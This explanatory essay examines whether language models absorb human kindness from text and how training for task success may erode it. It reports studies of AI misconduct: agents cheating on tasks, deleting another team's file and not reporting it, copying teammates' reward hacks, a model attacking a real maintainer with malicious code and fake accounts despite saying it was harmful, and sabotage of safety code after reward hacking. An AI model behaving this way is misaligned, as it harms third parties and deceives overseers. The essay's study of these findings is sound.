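A language model has never watched anyone hand back a dropped marker. It learns about helping from text, in which people comfort and forgive one another but also cheat and threaten. Software first splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words, and the model then gives every possible next token a probability. After "The old man dropped his keys, so the girl", it might give "picked" a probability of 0.2. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. The usual measure of error is

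−ln p

where p is the probability the model gave to the right token. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the error from 1.61 to 0.69.

The model generates text by picking a token according to its own probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. A model trained only to predict text is called a pretrained predictor, or base model. Post-training then turns it into an assistant or agent, for example by rewarding answers that people rate highly or solutions that pass an automatic test.

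### From observation to behaviour

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that pretraining lets a model acquire human kindness in a way that no person could. Training on text in which people write a certain word in a certain context makes the model more likely to write that word there. Byrnes calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

A brain can't turn predictions directly into speech. A girl who listens to her father can learn to predict what he will say next, but to say it herself she has to send commands to her own mouth, which is the correspondence problem again. Byrnes concludes that people imitate because they want to, consciously or not, and that this desire always comes from reward. For example, you become more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does. A base model needs no such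 motive to imitate, so it will continue a bully's speech as readily as a nurse's.

In Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the brain's basic rewards. Eating when hungry feels good and pain feels bad, and some rewards are social, such as the pleasure of feeling liked or admired. A boy who has just read about trains wants to tell his friend because the friend's excitement is rewarding in itself. Admiration counts for more when it comes from someone who seems important, so a friend who approves of everything may gradually stop being worth impressing. Byrnes also counts compassion and spite as innate drives. He says he doesn't yet fully understand how these social drives work.

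Byrnes imagines an observer with no social drives who sees a man called Ahmed queue for a few minutes, get an ice cream and bother nobody. The observer learns that queuing leads to ice cream, and joins the queue only if it already wants some. It may also work out what Ahmed wants, but this need not involve caring about him, since hunters also work out what the animals they kill want. In Rigoli's terms, watching Ahmed changes the observer's transition function but not its reward function. Most people would react differently. They might feel sorry for Ahmed if he looked sad, or wonder whether the queue was a place to be seen.

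The same applies to kindness. An observer without social drives who watches a nurse comfort a patient learns how comforting works and what it achieves, and could use that knowledge to manipulate patients. Byrnes expects future AI to learn mainly from reward, as brains do, and to be ruthless unless someone works out how to build social drives into it. He thinks present models are mostly nice because they got their behaviour from people who were.

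His description of pretraining seems right, but automatic imitation suggests that the claim about reward is too strong. However, automatic imitation concerns brief movements, such as opening a hand, and doesn't explain why a teenager spends months learning to skateboard. Such learning looks more like a zebra finch practising his song.

### How training for success could wear kindness away

Byrnes divides a base model's behaviour into three parts: nice behaviour that stays nice, nice behaviour that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpiness and nonsense. Suppose the shares are 60%, 3% and 37%. Post-training on people's ratings removes most of the third part. Removing all of it would raise the first two shares to about 95% and 5%, but their ratio would still be 20 to 1, because raters can't tell the two kinds of nice behaviour apart.

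Next comes training for task success, which rewards whatever passes the test. Suppose the reliably nice behaviour succeeds in 50% of tasks and the opportunistic kind in 60%, because it cheats when honest methods fail. If each kind becomes more common in proportion to its success, the odds in favour of opportunism grow by a factor of

0.6 / 0.5 = 1.2

in each round of training. After 17 rounds, opportunism would be the more common of the two. But if cheating never paid, the factor would be 1 and the odds would not change, however long the training lasted. So the argument depends on how often misconduct pays during training. Byrnes accepts that developers can fix faulty tests that reward cheating, but doubts that they can remove the problem entirely.

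One might expect kindness to survive because post-training changes so little. Byrnes himself attributes 99% of a current model's competence to pretraining. In his partly invented example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is 10⁻⁵⁰ before any training, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings and 30% after training for task success. If each doubling of the probability counts as one bit, pretraining contributes 156 of the 164 bits, or 95%.

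However, a few bits can change a model's behaviour a lot. Raising the share of callous behaviour from 10% to 90% takes only 3.2 bits, and in Byrnes's example the last stage of training supplies 4.9 bits. A model could therefore get nearly all its abilities from human text and still lose most of the kindness it learned from that text.

### Did people absorb their kindness from culture?

A commenter on Byrnes's essay used Heyes's *Cognitive Gadgets* to question the contrast between people and models. The commenter suggested that infants pick up the idea that hidden objects still exist from living among people who take it for granted, without being rewarded for it. If children absorb prosociality in the same way, it might be sturdier than a reward-based account implies, in people and perhaps in models.

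Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks that have never seen another animal behave as if hidden objects still exist, so this understanding may not come from culture. More importantly, he argued, people in every society can think of being mean as well as kind, and they choose between the two whenever they deal with each other, depending on what they want. The commenter mostly conceded, but suggested that early imitation might still shape a child's drives.

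Byrnes is right that knowing about kindness doesn't make anyone choose it. But culture can affect what people want as well as what they know. The children who came to value plastic discs after watching others receive them may be a small example. An innate drive to fit in could explain this, but the local culture would still determine what children learned to want.

Another critic argued that most of the morality that matters for AI is learned, since ideas of what is right have changed so much since ancient Egypt. On this view, a model that learns from human writing gets its morality from much the same source as people do. Byrnes answered that people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, especially from those they look up to. He added that every moral movement draws on some innate feeling. Concern for distant strangers, for instance, draws on compassion, and no movement has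 campaigned for a goal unrelated to any innate feeling, such as trees having an even number of leaves.

Both views could be true of people, who might be born with a wish to follow norms and learn the norms themselves from their culture. That would fit the way children's sharing diverges between societies. But the views have different implications for models. If people need the innate drives only to adopt their culture, a model that adopts it through prediction might not need them. If people also need the drives to keep caring when it requires sacrifice, a model without them could learn all of a society's morality and still abandon it under pressure.

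The psychologist Alison Gopnik and her colleagues describe large models as *cultural technologies*, like writing, print and libraries, which let people use what others have already found out. On this view, a model could contain a great deal of human kindness without being kind, just as a library can. The description fits a base model well, since it will write a sermon or a threat depending on how the text begins. It is less helpful for an agent that works for hours on other people's computers, because the agent's tendencies affect those people whatever we call it.

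### Three kinds of inheritance

Suppose a model helps a user find a missing file. It may have inherited any of the following from human text:

- behaviour: it does what a helpful person would do in this situation
- a stable motive: it tends to act for people's benefit even when this hinders its task or nobody has asked
- the process that forms motives: it comes to care about new people and causes in the way that humans do.

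"Motive" here means only a lasting tendency to bring about a certain kind of outcome, so a model could have one without feeling anything. Each item is harder to demonstrate than the one before, just as it is easier to show that a toddler hands back a marker than to show why.

### Sharing money and sharing computers

Some evidence on behaviour comes from economic games. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give another, who has no say. Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, divided the money more fairly than people usually do. They also tested it on the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both betray. GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people.

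GPT-3.5 had already gone through post-training, so we can't tell from these results how much of its fairness came from pretraining. In another 2023 study, John Horton told a GPT-3 model that it cared only about fairness, or only about its own payoff, and its choices changed accordingly. A base model probably has no single level of generosity, because it continues whatever text it receives. To measure what post-training adds, an experimenter would need to give the base and post-trained versions of a model the same game with the same description of the player. Even then, the model would give up nothing by being generous, because the money is imaginary.

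Observing agents on ordinary tasks is a more realistic test. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often agents cheat to complete such tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

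By December 2026, Gray Swan had measured cheating in 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal.

All these models presumably learned from much of the same human writing, yet the highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. Pretraining on human text therefore doesn't guarantee decent conduct, and differences in later training probably explain much of the gap. A low rate is good for users, but it is weak evidence of concern for others, since an agent might leave the other team's file alone because its training punished cheating or because it recognised a test.

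Low rates of cheating can also depend on what an agent's teammates do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents, which could see a record of their teammates' work. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing that a teammate's cheat had succeeded. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

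The agents copied more than a particular trick. Among those that had earlier seen a successful cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. As in a two-action task, the difference of 38 percentage points is the effect of the demonstration. We can't tell from this whether the agents had learned that cheating was acceptable or had become more inclined to cheat, but in either case their motive to behave well was weak if one bad example could remove it.

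### Knowing that someone will be hurt

The clearest evidence that models can know what is right without acting on it comes from an accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026). No real-world harm resulted.

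Mythos 5 had referred to the people it targeted as "personas", so it may have taken them for part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. During long tasks, a model relies on a summary of its earlier work. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue on a simulated internet or asked it about the maintainer.

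After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it attacked just as often as before, and even with all 16 additions it still attacked in every run. The researchers then added a section stating DO NOT ATTACK, and the model attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

Evidence that someone would get hurt changed what the model said but not its behaviour, while an explicit prohibition stopped most of the attacks. This looks more like obedience than concern for the maintainer. The prohibition may also have cleared up a doubt about what the exercise allowed, but a model that cared about the maintainer would have had reason to stop even while in doubt.

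The model might still have suspected that the maintainer was simulated, as he was in the follow-up experiments. But its reasons were often bad. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such assistants too. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that allowed the attack to continue. They call this motivated reasoning and think the likely motive was completing the task, though they lacked the training information to confirm it. Anthropic likewise found, when it investigated other incidents, that Claude models had disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

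Other models besides Mythos 5 also acted against what they said. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol expressed concern about forbidden actions in AISI's exercises and then carried them out.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason given in its private reasoning when it didn't try.

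| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of bounds |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of bounds |
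| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 behaved equally well by this measure, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical difficulties, so it might do worse in an exercise where attacking was easier. The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was getting were fabricated.

The rate fell from 60% in Mythos 5 to almost nothing in Anthropic's later models, possibly because better training restored something like concern for others. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment (whether they act as intended), which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore don't confidently attribute the improvement to better motives. Toddlers help regardless of who is watching, and showing the same for models would require tests that they can't recognise.

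There is also evidence that pretraining leaves tendencies that later training doesn't erase. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Cameron Tice and colleagues pretrained small models on text that differed in how it portrayed AI. Adding documents about AI systems behaving well reduced the rate of misaligned choices in test scenarios from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about AI misbehaving increased it. Post-training weakened these differences but did not remove them. This supports Byrnes's view that a model's conduct comes largely from the text it is trained on. However, the tests measured which answers the models chose, and Mythos 5's answers were a poor guide to its actions.

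### How a model acquires a new motive

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users code with security flaws and didn't mention the flaws. The model then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by praising tyrants or saying that AI should enslave people. It gave such answers to a selected set of questions about 20% of the time, and to a broader set about 6% of the time. The original model gave none to the selected questions.

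In a control experiment, users asked for code with the same flaws to teach a class on computer security, and the misconduct did not spread. The model had learned to write the same code in both cases, so the difference must come from what the code implied about the assistant writing it.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, found a similar effect when a model was rewarded for cheating. The model learned to cheat on realistic programming tasks and later sabotaged code for safety research in 12% of trials, though its training had never rewarded sabotage. When the training instructions said cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated, but its other misconduct largely disappeared.

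These results support the idea that training for success can damage a model's conduct well beyond the tasks it was trained on. They also suggest that the damage depends on how the model interprets what it gets rewarded for, which is a little like the overjustification effect in the toddlers who had earned toy cubes. But people differ from models in an important way, because a programmer who writes careless code for a few months doesn't usually develop malicious views about unrelated subjects.

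One explanation is Anthropic's *persona selection model*, in which a base model can simulate many kinds of writer and post-training makes it settle on one, the assistant's persona. Someone who secretly plants security flaws is probably malicious in other ways too, so training on such flaws favours a malicious persona. The same reasoning is the basis for the hope that character training can preserve a humane persona. A few examples of helpfulness might be enough to select a character with other human virtues too.

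*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, a sceptical essay, accepts this model for the sake of argument. In its example, a baby gets in the way of a robot fetching coffee. A friendly persona can prevent harm either by not thinking of kicking the baby aside or by rejecting the idea once it comes up. But human text contains no examples of a kind superintelligence, so a persona would have to extrapolate as it became more capable. It would do so by working through enormous numbers of programming and mathematics problems, which is not how people's values mature. The essay concludes that its values would differ from those a person would have reached.

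One reply was that people who enhanced their own intelligence would have no examples to follow either, so the difficulty isn't specific to models. Another was that the motives strengthened by earlier training would mostly persist, so a model wouldn't suddenly discover that it was superintelligent and start guessing how to behave. That is reassuring only if those motives were good. A commenter on one of Byrnes's later essays thought that repeating character training as the model went on learning would more likely than not keep it nice.

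The replies are reasonable, but the experiments with flawed code and cheating show that a persona can change quickly and that modest changes to the instructions can protect it. We don't know whether this protection would last through much longer training, and nobody has shown that a model forms new attachments or moral concerns in the way people do.

### Byrnes's limits and a proof

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes predicts that language models will stay fairly nice but never get far beyond what people have written if they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. He argues that taking them further would require making them pursue goals by whatever means work, and that they would then become ruthless unless researchers find a way to prevent it.

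In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had been unable to prove since 1859. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof came via Anthropic's Claude and is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. No human text contained a proof for the model to copy. Imitation may therefore take a model much further than Byrnes expected, as one of his critics had argued, or training for success may already have taken models beyond imitation.

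Byrnes has a stricter standard. He imagines sealing millions of models in a virtual world for thousands of years, then checking whether they have invented new sciences, and further sciences based on those, as humanity did. He thinks current language models could never do this, because they would need to keep learning from their own ideas and have some standard for deciding which ones to keep. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't meet this test, because people had already posed the problem and developed the field around it, and Lean provided an outside standard. But nobody had worked out the proof itself.

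If reward for correct proofs produced this ability, models may already have gone some way in the direction that Byrnes considers dangerous. Mathematics is unusual, though, because a sound proof checker rejects any false proof, however well disguised, so models have little chance to get reward by cheating. Training an agent to finish jobs on other people's computers offers many more opportunities, because a test may confirm that the job is done without detecting whether the agent harmed anyone in the process.
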